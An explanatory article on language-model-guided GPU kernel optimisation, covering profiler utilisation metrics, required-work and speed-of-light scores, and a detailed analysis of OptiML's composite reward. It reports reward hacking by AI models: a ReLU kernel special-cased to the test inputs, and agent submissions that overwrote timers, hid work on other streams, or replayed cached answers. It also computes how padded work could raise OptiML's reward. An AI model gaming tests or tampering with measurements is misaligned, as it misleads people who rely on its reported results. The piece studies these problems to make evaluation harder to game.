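# How LLM-guided code search games utilisation metrics, and how timing checks and filters counter it

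## Background: how a language model searches for faster code

In LLM-guided code search, a large language model (LLM) rewrites a program many times to make it faster, and a second program tests and times each rewrite. Much recent research concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic inside AI systems, where faster code saves money and electricity. The search needs a score to rank the rewrites. Run time is the obvious choice, but some systems combine it with hardware readings, such as how busy the processor is, and a rewrite can raise those readings without finishing any sooner.

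### Kernels, fast and slow

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, defines kernels as functions that run N times in parallel, in N different threads, whereas an ordinary function runs once. Modal's *GPU Glossary* calls starting a kernel a "launch". Each kernel launches once and returns once, however many threads it uses. Few AI developers write kernels themselves. They write in PyTorch, a Python library that calls ready-made kernels, including those in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library.

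Two kernels can compute the same numbers at very different speeds, mostly because of how they move data. *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022) describes one programmer's successive versions of a matrix multiplication, all using the same mathematics, in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. In the first version, each thread computes one entry of the result, fetching the row and column it needs from the GPU's main memory. For matrices of 4,092 by 4,092 numbers, those fetches could total 548 gigabytes without caching, while reading the inputs and writing the result requires at least 268 megabytes. This version ran at 1.3% of the speed of cuBLAS. The second changed two lines so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses and the hardware could combine their reads, and it reached 8.5%. Later versions copied blocks of the matrices into a small,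 fast memory on the chip and reused them there. The last version reached 93.7% of cuBLAS's speed.

The gap is narrower on newer hardware but still there. In JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a tutorial for a recent generation of NVIDIA GPUs, a basic kernel starts at 59.4% of cuBLAS's performance and reaches 109.6% after six optimisation steps. Hand-tuned kernels can also take years to appear and then lose efficiency on new hardware. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel central to modern language models. It appeared five years after the Transformer architecture it speeds up, and its second version lost 47% of its hardware utilisation when moved from NVIDIA's A100 GPU to the next, the H100. These problems have led to interest in automating kernel optimisation.

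### What a profiler reports

A timer gives one number per run, while a profiler records what the hardware did during the run. Nsight Compute, the profiler described in NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, reports counters, such as instructions executed or bytes moved, and also expresses them as a percentage of the peak rate the hardware could sustain. It also samples the state of the threads, which shows whether they were waiting for an instruction, data from memory, the result of an earlier calculation, or other threads. Profiling takes time because the GPU can collect only a limited number of counters at once, so the profiler replays the kernel in several passes and restores its memory between them.

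In the matrix example, the third version of the kernel used the fast on-chip memory but ran at only 12.8% of cuBLAS's speed. The profiler showed that most of its instructions were memory loads and that threads were waiting for on-chip memory. These readings guided the next version, which targeted those loads and reached 36.5%. But the third version also read data from main memory at a higher rate than cuBLAS, despite running at about an eighth of the speed, because it did so little arithmetic with each byte. Ranking the two kernels by memory throughput would therefore have put the slower one first.

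### One round of the search

*Prior Knowledge or Search* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as sharing a loop of proposing, evaluating and revising code. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, and the model receives earlier results through its prompt, as a score, a compiler error or a profiling report.

Suppose the search starts from the slow matrix multiplication above. The model receives the code, perhaps with a profile showing that it reads 15 gigabytes per second from memory that can deliver 768, and proposes the two-line change. The changed code is a candidate, one of many versions the search will try. A program called the harness compiles, tests and times each candidate. If a candidate does not compile, some harnesses return the error to the model and give it a few attempts at repair. If it compiles, the harness runs it and the original on the same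 random inputs and compares the outputs. The comparison allows a small difference because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

The harness then times the candidate. The one in *OptiML* (Bhattacharjee, Ping and colleagues, 2026) makes two warm-up runs, averages the next ten, and reads the counters in separate passes. A harness may also apply rules unrelated to speed. The one in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) marks a candidate invalid if, for instance, it alters the timing functions, and an invalid candidate can never become the best attempt on its task. The remaining candidates are scored relative to the baseline, the version of the code used for comparison. In this example, the timing and profiler results agree. The kernel runs more than six times as fast, and memory throughput rises from 15 to 110 gigabytes per second.

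A rule then decides which code the model builds on next. In a single chain, the model always revises its latest version. In a tree, the search can return to any earlier version and branch from it. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) and OptiML both use Monte Carlo tree search, which divides attempts between branches that have scored well and branches it has tried less. In an evolving population, the system keeps an archive of varied kernels and samples parents from it for the model to alter, as *KernelFoundry* (2026) does.

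Trees and populations make up for the models' weakness at exploring. When Redko and colleagues gave models ten random points on a simple function and asked for the next step, the models always proposed a point close to the best one so far, so something outside the model has to direct it elsewhere. But the search now uses scores to choose which candidates to build on as well as to rank them, so later attempts tend to build on a candidate with an undeserved high score.

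### KernelBench, the common test bed

Most studies of kernel-writing models use KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues released in February 2025. It has 250 tasks, each of which gives the model a piece of PyTorch code to replace with something faster. Of these, 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences of operations that one kernel might fuse, and 50 are complete neural networks. The harness compares the candidate's outputs with PyTorch's on five random inputs, then compares their run times over repeated trials. It measures isolated speedup, which is baseline time divided by candidate time when the code runs alone in the harness. The main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch, so fast_1 counts every correct candidate that is faster than PyTorch.

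At release, the best models managed that on fewer than 20% of tasks on average in a single attempt. A chain of ten attempts did much better. DeepSeek-R1 went from 36% to 72% on the short sequences when it was given its errors and timings.

Scores have risen a great deal since, and so have doubts about them. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in May 2026. The best of them, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43 under the standard protocol but only 0.88, slower than PyTorch, under a stricter one. On the short sequences, most of the drop came from the baseline. The standard protocol leaves PyTorch in a slow mode, although a single line of code lets it use the GPU's faster matrix units at slightly lower precision. This slow baseline inflates every kernel's speedup without anyone using a trick. The rest of the drop came from candidates that failed when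 the testers scaled the inputs or flipped their signs.

KernelBench scores correctness and speedup and nothing else. Hardware readings enter when the designers of a search system put them into its score.

### Why designers add proxies to run time

The first problem with measuring run time is noise. NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* reports that launching a kernel that does nothing takes 2.70 microseconds on average. The relative standard deviation is 16% because the processor that issues the launch keeps changing its clock speed. This hardly matters for a kernel that runs for several milliseconds, but dozens of the original KernelBench tasks ran for only microseconds. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, enlarged them for this reason, and one simple task went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The values in the matrices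 also affect run time, and JAX warns readers not to trust matrix benchmarks that leave out how the inputs were distributed.

Noise of this sort can overwhelm a search. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied CPU programs rather than GPU kernels. When they reran unchanged code on machines that were also training the model, its rank among human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, so an optimiser relying on those timings would mostly have been responding to noise.

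Repeating a measurement reduces the noise but takes more GPU time for every candidate. Even a precise timing does not show why a kernel is slow. A candidate may fix a memory problem and create a new problem elsewhere, and its run time reflects only the net effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite both the difficulty of measurement and the missing explanation as reasons to look beyond run time.

So designers use proxies, which are quantities that a system scores in place of the goal because measuring them takes less computation or gives more information. Hardware readings are used because they are informative. OptiML, for example, adds changes in several such readings to its run-time score. Collecting these readings requires many replays, so they save money only if they lead the search to a good kernel in fewer attempts.

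A milder way to use a profile is to show it to the model but leave it out of the score. Ouyang and colleagues did this in their chain experiments, giving the model a breakdown of where the time went. Across three models and three levels of difficulty, adding the profile to the other feedback raised fast_1 in six of the nine cases and lowered it in three. A profile in the prompt may help or distract the model, but candidates can gain points from the readings only when they count towards the score.

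### Misleading scores and false measurements

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal it is meant to measure. For kernels, *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes it as exploiting loopholes in the evaluation without solving the task. The model does not have to intend to deceive, because the search keeps any code that scores well, whether it inflates the score by accident or through a deliberate trick.

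*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The same distinction applies to kernel search.

Some scores mislead even though every measurement is accurate, because of what the designers chose to measure. For example, a kernel can keep the arithmetic units busier by doing unnecessary calculations, and the profiler will correctly report higher utilisation. Zhang and colleagues found a case that didn't involve a profiler. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but the test inputs contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The outputs matched, the timer worked properly, and the kernel scored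 a speedup of 374.

False measurements, by contrast, occur when the harness records something that did not happen. A candidate can overwrite the timing function so that it returns a small number, or send its work to a second stream, a separate queue of GPU work that the timer does not measure. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another kind of AI chip, describes the result as a measured interval that "no longer reflects candidate execution". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had anticipated the general pattern, in which an agent that seeks reward may have an incentive to alter the program that computes it.

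Both kinds occur in practice. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the physical limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 259, computed at lower precision than the task required. Their recorded times were accurate, but their scores were misleading. Another 134 overwrote timing functions or similar code, and 100 hid work on a second stream. These counts include only the submissions that the checks caught, and the number they missed is unknown.

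*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) points out that the same act can count as gaming or as tampering, depending on how the reward is defined. One example is the 67 kernels in SOL-ExecBench that stored their answers during the correctness test and replayed them while the timer ran. The timer correctly measured the duration of the call, so if that duration is the reward, this is gaming and the score is misleading. If the reward is instead the time needed to compute the answer, the measurement is false and this is tampering.

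The distinction between false measurements and misleading scores still matters because they need different remedies. Designers can guard against false measurements by keeping the timer out of the candidate's reach, waiting for all streams to finish, and changing the inputs between runs. To fix misleading scores, they have to change what they score, because even a tamper-proof harness would accurately measure high utilisation for a kernel full of useless arithmetic.

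## What utilisation measures, and how redundant work raises it

Utilisation is the share of a hardware unit's capacity that a program uses while it runs:

utilisation = executed work ÷ (time × peak rate)

Executed work is everything the unit did during the run, such as the bytes it moved or the instructions it executed. The peak rate is the most work it can do per second, so time multiplied by peak rate gives the most work it could have done.

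Utilisation rises when a program does the same work in less time, which is what a designer wants. It also rises when the program does more work, if the work grows by a larger proportion than the time.

Suppose a graphics card can move 2,000 GB per second to and from its memory, and a kernel takes 8 ms to complete a task that requires moving 8 GB. The card could have moved 16 GB in that time, so memory utilisation is 50%. Adding 3.2 GB of useless reads might increase the run time to 9 ms. The kernel would then move 11.2 GB out of a possible 18 GB, raising utilisation to 62% even though the kernel takes 12.5% longer. The extra reads would raise utilisation as long as the run time stayed below 11.2 ms. Conversely, an optimiser that deletes the useless reads makes the kernel faster but lowers its utilisation.

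The useless reads are redundant work, meaning computation or data movement that the correct output does not require. Redundant work can be unintentional. The slow matrix multiplication described earlier fetched the same rows and columns repeatedly because its author wrote it in the most obvious way.

### Why useless work can cost little or no time

The units of a GPU work at the same time, so the slowest one largely determines the run time. Suppose the kernel in the example takes 8 ms because of its arithmetic, while the memory could deliver the required 8 GB in 4 ms. If the arithmetic and memory transfers overlapped perfectly, the kernel could move another 8 GB, reach 100% memory utilisation and still finish in 8 ms.

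Capacity can also go unused when no unit is the bottleneck. GPU threads run in groups of 32 called warps. When one warp has to wait for data, a scheduler issues an instruction from another warp that is ready. According to NVIDIA, if no warp is ready, the scheduler skips that cycle. Useless instructions that do not have to wait can fill some of these cycles.

In practice, work on one unit can slow the others. Extra reads can push useful data out of a cache, and extra variables take up registers, the small stores that hold each thread's values. Most redundant work therefore adds some run time, like the additional millisecond in the example. But if it adds none, the wasteful kernel and the lean one have the same run time, and any points for utilisation will rank the wasteful one higher.

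NVIDIA's *The Peak-Performance-Percentage Analysis Method for Optimizing Any GPU Workload* gives a measured example from computer graphics. A program that adds motion blur to an image exits early for most pixels because they hardly move. To find out what was holding the program back, NVIDIA's engineers deleted the early exit, so that every pixel went through the full calculation. They then made two real improvements to this slower version, storing colours in a more compact format and unrolling a loop (writing out its repetitions one after another) so that the compiler could group its memory reads.

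| Version | Run time | Processor utilisation | Active warps (maximum 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with early exit | 0.70 ms | 40.7% | 37.0 |
| Early exit deleted | 5.05 ms | 47.2% | 62.0 |
| Compact colours added | 4.25 ms | 63.7% | 62.8 |
| Loop unrolled as well | 3.44 ms | 81.9% | 45.6 |

The version in the last row has the highest utilisation, but it takes almost five times as long as the original in the first row, which has the lowest, because it processes pixels that the original skips. The engineers knew this and only wanted a simpler program to study. A search that scored the four versions by utilisation would have chosen the last one. From the second row down, utilisation rises as run time falls, so a designer looking only at those three versions would conclude that it is a good proxy for speed.

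### How Nsight Compute builds its percentages

Nsight Compute's "Speed of Light" section gives one headline percentage of peak for the processors and one for the memory. According to NVIDIA, each is the highest percentage among many counters. One busy sub-unit can therefore set the figure.

The compute throughput figure for NVIDIA's Turing GPUs combines 20 constituents, which Magnus listed in *Metric references and description*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Some are arithmetic pipelines for different kinds of number, but others handle memory instructions or move values in and out of registers. A kernel can therefore show high "compute" throughput while doing little arithmetic.

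This regularly confuses people. In *Why the Compute Throughput's value is different from the actual Performance*, a user found a compute throughput of 0.64% for a program whose arithmetic ran at 0.13% of the peak. In *What does "Memory Throughput" in Nsight Compute mean?*, the profiler reported a memory throughput of 67.56% for a kernel that moved 329.5 GB per second, about a third of the card's maximum of 1,008 GB per second. The reported figure came from another part of the memory system, which was busier than the main memory.

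The utilisation figure is the maximum across sub-units, so if the busiest is at 50%, useless work on a sub-unit at 10% changes nothing until that sub-unit passes 50%. Useless work on the busiest sub-unit raises the figure immediately, but is also more likely to slow the kernel down. Real improvements can also go unnoticed in a search if they affect a part of the chip that was not the busiest.

The reading also depends on the denominator. Nsight Compute can divide by all elapsed cycles or only by those in which the unit was active. A unit that works at full speed for 1 ms and then sits idle for 9 ms scores 10% by elapsed cycles and 100% by active cycles. NVIDIA's engineers prefer elapsed cycles because idle time then shows up as a low percentage. NVIDIA's "sustained" peak is the highest long-run rate for typical operations, and a reading can occasionally exceed 100% of it. *System Speed-of-Light*,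 the equivalent page for AMD's profiler, warns that some of its peaks assume the highest possible clock speed, which may be unrealistic for some programs. AMD's figures also count the operations the chip executed, so redundant arithmetic raises them too.

NVIDIA's engineers use these percentages for diagnosis. If the highest one is below 60%, they look for ways to raise it. If it is above 80%, they advise removing work from the busiest unit, and between the two they try both. They also use it to estimate the possible speedup. A program at 50% that could reach 90% might become 1.8 times as fast, provided that it does the same work. A reward that gives points for a higher percentage leaves out both the 80% rule and the condition that the work stay the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include such points in OptiML's reward, along with points for reducing the work counters.

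### Occupancy

Occupancy, the last column of the table above, is an older example of a percentage that programmers tried to maximise. It is the number of warps active on a processor divided by the maximum number that processor can hold. A warp counts as active even while it waits for data, so occupancy does not measure executed work.

High occupancy helps hide delays, up to a point, because a scheduler with more warps to choose from is more likely to find one that is ready. But NVIDIA states that higher occupancy does not always bring higher performance. According to the reply to Lakshay, a kernel can fill the processors with warps that barely use any arithmetic unit, while a handful of warps can keep the floating-point units completely busy.

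More warps also leave fewer registers for each thread. In the motion-blur program, unrolling the loop let each thread have more reads under way at once, but each thread then needed more registers to hold the results. Active warps fell from 62.8 to 45.6, and the program became 24% faster. The scheduler already had enough instructions to issue, so losing warps did not slow the program down. A search that scored programs by occupancy would have given the faster version a lower score.

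### Counting only the required work

The obvious repair is to change the numerator:

required-work utilisation = required work ÷ (time × peak rate)

The numerator now depends only on the task, so extra reads don't increase it. In the example, the kernel with useless reads moves 11.2 GB in 9 ms, but only the 8 GB that the task requires count. At the peak rate it could have moved 18 GB in that time, so it scores 44%, while the original kernel stays at 50%. Since the peak rate is also fixed, the measure can rise only if the kernel takes less time.

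That makes it safe against redundant work, but for a single task on a single card, the measure is just run time in another form. It ranks candidates in the same order, with the same noise, so it adds no information when choosing between two of them. It does make scores from different tasks comparable, and it shows how much room is left for improvement. A score of 50% means that the kernel could be at most twice as fast without reducing the required work.

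The profiler's executed-work utilisation is still useful alongside required-work utilisation. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of executed work to required work, because time and peak rate cancel out. For the padded kernel this is 62% divided by 44%, or about 1.4, so the kernel moves about 40% more data than it needs to.

### The same repair in language-model training

Developers of language models ran into this problem several years ago. Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. In large models these can take up more memory than a GPU has, so developers often discard them and recompute them during the backward pass.

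This recomputation is redundant by the definition above, since the output does not depend on doing the calculation twice. It can let a model fit on the available hardware, but it takes time. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, observed that recomputing everything added 30–40% to the execution time. The paper distinguishes hardware FLOPs utilisation, which counts all the floating-point operations that the chips execute, including repeated ones, from model FLOPs utilisation, which counts only those that the model's mathematics requires. Recomputation therefore raises only the hardware measure.

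The same paper reports that removing most of the recomputation from a 530-billion-parameter model running on 2,240 GPUs raised model FLOPs utilisation from 42.1% to 54.2%, a 29% gain in speed. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so repeating the forward pass raises the total by roughly a third. The slower run's 42.1% would therefore be about 56% on the hardware measure, which would have made the two runs look about equal despite the difference in speed.

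Model FLOPs utilisation is now a standard measure. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) processed per second, multiplied by the operations required per token and divided by the hardware's peak rate. It adds that the hardware's own utilisation reading can stay high while model FLOPs utilisation drops, as happens when the chips are mostly waiting for memory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses model FLOPs utilisation, excluding recomputation, as a main measure of training performance and reports 21% for the main stage of training.

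### Who decides what is required

Calculating utilisation requires choosing which operations to count in the numerator, and the choice is not always obvious. The Beam developers estimate the required operations as six times the number of parameters that the model uses for each token. They leave out the core of the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. In the main training stage this was about 2% of the total, so including it would raise utilisation from 21% to roughly 21.4%. They report 13.7% for a later stage with longer texts, where the omission probably matters more because attention's share of the work tends to grow with text length.

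Whether the formula counts recomputation makes a bigger difference. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job for which the software reported 26% utilisation while the hardware counters indicated 34%. The software's formula left out recomputation. When the investigators included it, the software's figure rose to 33%, although the job ran no faster. They had good reason to include it, since they wanted to check the counters against the software, but the new figure was in effect a hardware measure.

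These disagreements have little effect on a code search, because an error in the numerator multiplies every candidate's score on a task by the same factor. The ranking stays the same as long as the numerator is fixed during the search and shared by all candidates. The error does distort comparisons between tasks and estimates of how much improvement is still possible.

Suppose a candidate uses a better algorithm that does the example task with 5 GB of traffic instead of 8 GB and takes 6 ms, making it a third faster than the original. The card could have moved 12 GB in that time, so the ordinary utilisation reading falls from 50% to 42%. If the designers keep the numerator at 8 GB, required-work utilisation rises to 67%, as it should. If they decide that the task requires only 5 GB and update the numerator for this candidate alone, its score falls back to 42% and the search rejects a real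 improvement.

Keeping the numerator fixed also causes a problem. If the candidate got down to 3 ms, it would score 133%. The percentage would no longer indicate how close the kernel is to the hardware limit, because the numerator is based on what the old algorithm required. The sensible response is to recalculate the limit and rescore every candidate against it.

### The SOL score

*SOL-ExecBench* applies the idea of required work to kernel benchmarks. Its "speed of light", or SOL, is a computed minimum run time for each task, which is different from the percentages that Nsight Compute measures on a running kernel. A tool called SOLAR runs the reference program, a plain PyTorch version of the task, and records its operations and the sizes of its inputs and outputs. It then translates each operation into a standard notation from which it can count the arithmetic and the data movement. The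 limit is whichever of the two would take longer at the hardware's peak rate:

SOL limit = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

The byte count assumes that one kernel can combine the steps without sending intermediate results to main memory and back. For example, one task multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It has to move about 126 MB, which would take about 0.016 ms on a GPU with a bandwidth of 8 TB per second. The arithmetic takes longer, so it sets the limit at 0.06 ms.

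The score compares the candidate's run time T with this limit L and with the run time B of a baseline:

SOL score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and very slow candidates approach 0. In the running example, moving 8 GB at the peak rate takes 4 ms, so L is 4 ms. With a baseline of 10 ms, the original kernel scores 0.60 and the one with useless reads scores 0.55. Run time is the only property of the candidate that the formula uses, so redundant work can't raise the score, but a falsely low time measurement can.

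Within one task, the SOL score ranks candidates in the same order as run time, but it is more useful than speedup for comparing results across tasks. In *SOL-ExecBench*, kernels with the same threefold speedup over PyTorch closed from less than 20% to more than 80% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. A threefold speedup is less impressive when the starting point was very slow.

The benchmark's developers also report that the SOL score has a correlation of 0.98 with the share of the gap closed, against 0.81 for speedup. When the baseline is the PyTorch program, a high correlation is almost guaranteed, because the score equals 1 ÷ (2 − share closed). The correlation also doesn't test whether the limits are right.

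Some of SOLAR's limits may be inaccurate. SOLAR uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so if a matrix consists mostly of zeros, a kernel that skips them may do less work than the limit assumes. A GPU that slows down to save power or avoid overheating may also be unable to reach the limit, however good the kernel is.

When a candidate beats the limit, the benchmark therefore treats the result as a reason to review both the limit and the kernel. *CANN Bench* does much the same for Huawei's AI chips. It models six kinds of hardware unit instead of two and searches for the arrangement of the work that gives the lowest possible time. It allows scores above 1 but flags them for review, and gives three possible explanations: the limit was too loose, the candidate interfered with the measurement, or the analysis missed something about the hardware.

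Such a review may have to establish what the task requires. The ReLU kernel described earlier, which returned its input unchanged, did all the work the test inputs required, but less than ReLU requires in general. This would be a valid optimisation if real inputs were never negative. Real inputs do include negative numbers, so the kernel is wrong, but neither the timer nor a computed limit can distinguish the two cases.

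## A composite reward taken apart: OptiML

OptiML, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues released in February 2026, writes CUDA kernels and speeds them up. Its composite reward is a weighted sum that increases with utilisation and with reductions in data moved or instructions executed relative to the baseline. Redundant work raises utilisation but also adds data movement or instructions, so the gain and loss in reward might cancel. Whether they do depends on the weights, and the developers published enough of them to check.

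### How the search runs

OptiML has two parts. The first, OptiML-G, combines three open code models of about seven billion parameters each and writes a kernel from a plain-English description. The second, OptiML-X, improves that kernel or one the user supplies, and only this part uses the reward.

OptiML-X receives only the code, so a language model first infers what inputs the kernel takes and their likely sizes. The model also plans the tests, which use small inputs to reveal crashes, followed by random inputs of several sizes. The harness then times and profiles the original kernel to get a baseline.

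The system then runs six rounds of tree search. In each round, the language model, GPT-5 mini, reads an earlier version of the code with its profiler readings, lists possible causes of slowness and proposes an edit to address one. If the edited kernel fails to compile or fails a test, it receives a large negative reward. Otherwise the system computes the kernel's reward and credits it to that version and all its ancestors.

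In the matrix multiplication example, the search started from a simple kernel written by GPT-5.1, much like the slow one described earlier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list three representative edits, which copy blocks of 16 by 16 numbers into on-chip memory, load four numbers at a time, and limit loop unrolling to save registers. The search cut the run time from 7.20 to 4.62, a speedup of 1.56. The baseline was GPT-5.1's kernel, not a tuned library such as cuBLAS, so the speedup doesn't measure how close the result is to expert code.

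### The reward, term by term

The first term is for run time:

time term = tanh(0.40 × (baseline time − candidate time) ÷ baseline time)

Tanh is almost linear near zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1, so one extreme result can't dominate the search. A candidate that takes 10% less time than the baseline earns 0.04, and one that takes half the time earns 0.20. Even a candidate that took no time would earn only 0.38.

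The second term is the proxy sum. It has six parts, three for utilisation and three for work counters. The utilisation parts use Nsight Compute's percentages for the processors, the main memory and the texture unit, which shares a small cache, known as L1, with the rest of the processor. The counters are the bytes that move to and from main memory, the 32-byte pieces of data that pass through L1, and the instructions executed. Each part is a weight multiplied by a change from the baseline:

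utilisation part = weight × (candidate percentage − baseline percentage) ÷ 100

work part = weight × (baseline count − candidate count) ÷ baseline count

The weights depend on what seems to limit the kernel. If memory utilisation exceeds processor utilisation by more than 7.5 percentage points, OptiML treats the kernel as memory-bound and triples the weights for memory utilisation and memory traffic. If processor utilisation is higher by that margin, it treats the kernel as compute-bound and triples the weights for processor utilisation and instructions.

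| Part of the proxy sum | Mixed | Memory-bound | Compute-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor utilisation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Memory utilisation | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Texture utilisation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Instructions executed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Main-memory traffic | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| L1 traffic | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The matrix multiplication counts as compute-bound, since its processor utilisation was 71% and its memory utilisation 8%. Its run time fell by 36%, which gives a time term of 0.142. Processor utilisation rose to 78%, and the three utilisation parts together add 0.050. L1 traffic fell by 28% and instructions by 6%, which adds another 0.062. Main-memory traffic rose by 25%, which subtracts 0.038 even though the kernel got much faster. The proxy terms therefore sum to 0.074, about half the time term.

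The third term penalises candidates that Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider pathological. One penalty applies when a kernel uses local memory, which they take as a sign that it has run out of registers. According to NVIDIA, the compiler then moves the overflow to local memory, which despite its name is in the GPU's main memory and is about as slow to access. Another penalty applies when a kernel uses too many registers. The last penalises inflated work, when memory traffic or the instruction count exceeds a set multiple of the baseline, for example 1.5 times. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not publish the size of these penalties.

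The fourth term comes from a language model acting as a judge. It reads a description of the edit and the measurements taken before and after it, and gives a score between −1 and 1 for whether the edit plausibly fixed the problem it was meant to fix. It also labels the candidate KEEP or DISCARD.

The total is a weighted sum:

reward = a × time term + b × proxy sum + c × judge's score − penalties

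Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not give values for the mixing weights a, b and c. They say only that they chose the weights to keep the time term dominant.

### Do the work counters cancel redundant work?

Each utilisation term can be paired with a counter. Processor utilisation pairs with instructions, memory utilisation with main-memory traffic, and texture utilisation with L1 traffic. Redundant work changes both metrics in a pair, and the two changes have opposite effects on the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not calculate the net effect, but it follows from their formulas and weights.

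Suppose a candidate takes exactly as long as the baseline but does more work on one unit. The work grows by a fraction f, so f = 0.3 means 30% more. The unit's utilisation was U0, written as a fraction, and because the time is unchanged it grows in the same proportion, from U0 to U0 × (1 + f). The utilisation part therefore gains w_util × f × U0, while the work part loses w_work × f. Together:

net change = f × (w_util × U0 − w_work)

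The candidate gains points whenever U0 is larger than w_work ÷ w_util. This threshold is 50% for both compute-bound kernels (0.30 ÷ 0.60) and memory-bound kernels (0.45 ÷ 0.90). It is also 50% for both pairs in mixed kernels, because the tripling multiplies both weights equally. For the texture pair, the threshold is 150% (0.15 ÷ 0.10), so the L1 counter always outweighs the gain in texture utilisation.

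The break-even point exists because the reward measures changes in utilisation in percentage points of the hardware's peak, but changes in work as a share of the kernel's own baseline. Doing 30% more work raises utilisation by 3 points if a unit is 10% busy and by 21 points if it is 70% busy, but the work counter lowers the reward by no more in the second case than in the first.

The counters therefore offer the least protection when a kernel keeps a unit busy, as many kernels for OptiML's own tasks do. GPT-5.1 on its own produced a kernel that compiled for eight of the 20 tasks, and in five of those eight, utilisation of the processors or the main memory was above 50%. The highest figure was 92% memory utilisation, for a kernel that copies a matrix.

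If a compute-bound kernel has a processor utilisation of 60%, adding 30% more instructions without increasing its run time raises utilisation by 18 points to 78%. This adds 0.60 × 0.18 = 0.108 to the reward, while the penalty for the extra instructions subtracts 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09. The candidate therefore scores 0.018 higher than the baseline without being any faster.

That gain is small, but so are the rewards for real improvements. If 0.40 is the sensitivity inside the tanh, and the time term and proxy sum count equally, the padded kernel would score the same as a kernel that takes 4.5% less time with no change in its readings, because that time saving would also earn 0.018.

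A small slowdown erases the gain, because it reduces the time term and also lowers utilisation by spreading the extra work over a longer run. The padded kernel still scores higher than the baseline when it is 1% slower, but not once it is about 2% slower.

Padding can raise the reward only so far, because utilisation cannot go much above 100%. A unit that is already very busy has no room for more work. One that is barely above 50% has room, but padding it adds almost nothing to the reward. The gain is largest when utilisation starts at about 71% and padding adds 41% more work. The reward then rises by 0.051 for a compute-bound kernel and 0.077 for a memory-bound one, as much as from cutting the run time by 13% and 19% respectively. The simple matrix multiplication started at almost exactly 71%, although it is doubtful that such a kernel could take on 41% more instructions without slowing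 down.

With a limit of 1.5 times the baseline, the penalty for inflated work would not stop this, because the best case stays below the limit. If the run time doesn't change, any unit that starts above 67% utilisation reaches 100% before its work reaches 1.5 times the baseline. The penalty guards against grossly wasteful kernels, most of which would also be slow.

### What could change the result

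The calculation assumes that the extra work adds no runtime, which is uncommon in practice. It also treats each pair separately, but instructions rarely affect only one. A useless read from main memory, for example, is also an instruction, and its data normally passes through L1. If a memory-bound kernel with 10% processor utilisation and 20% texture utilisation raises all three counters by the same fraction, the break-even point for memory utilisation rises from 50% to about 73%. Useless arithmetic on values already in registers fits the simple formula better, because it adds instructions without memory traffic.

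Concentrating the extra work has the opposite effect, because the headline percentage for the processors depends only on the busiest sub-unit. If the busiest arithmetic pipeline handles half of all instructions, then adding 10% more instructions, all on that pipeline, raises its workload by 20%. Utilisation then rises twice as fast as the instruction count, and the break-even point drops to 25%. Useless instructions on an idle pipeline would lower the score without changing the headline percentage.

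The mixing weights matter more than either of these details. With a sensitivity of 0.40, the time term can never exceed 0.38, while the proxy weights for a compute-bound kernel add up to 1.60. Bhattacharjee and colleagues intend the time term to dominate, so it probably has to be weighted more heavily than the proxy sum. If its weight were three times as large, the gain of 0.018 would be equivalent to cutting the run time by only 1.5%. The paper's list of weights also labels the 0.40 "time mixing", which suggests that it multiplies the whole term. For small changes, that reading gives almost the same result if the sensitivity inside the tanh and the multiplier on the proxy sum are both 1.

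A second set of published weights could reverse the sign. OptiML applies "small penalties" when a term gets worse, and the weight for extra instructions is 0.03. But the formula for the proxy sum already subtracts points for extra instructions, and the paper doesn't explain how the two deductions combine. For the compute-bound example, the possible readings give quite different answers:

| How the weight of 0.03 applies | Net change for the padded kernel |
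|---|---|
| It has no effect in this case | +0.018 |
| It replaces the ordinary weight of 0.30 | +0.099 |
| It adds to the ordinary weight | +0.009 |
| It is a fixed deduction, on top of the ordinary loss | −0.012 |

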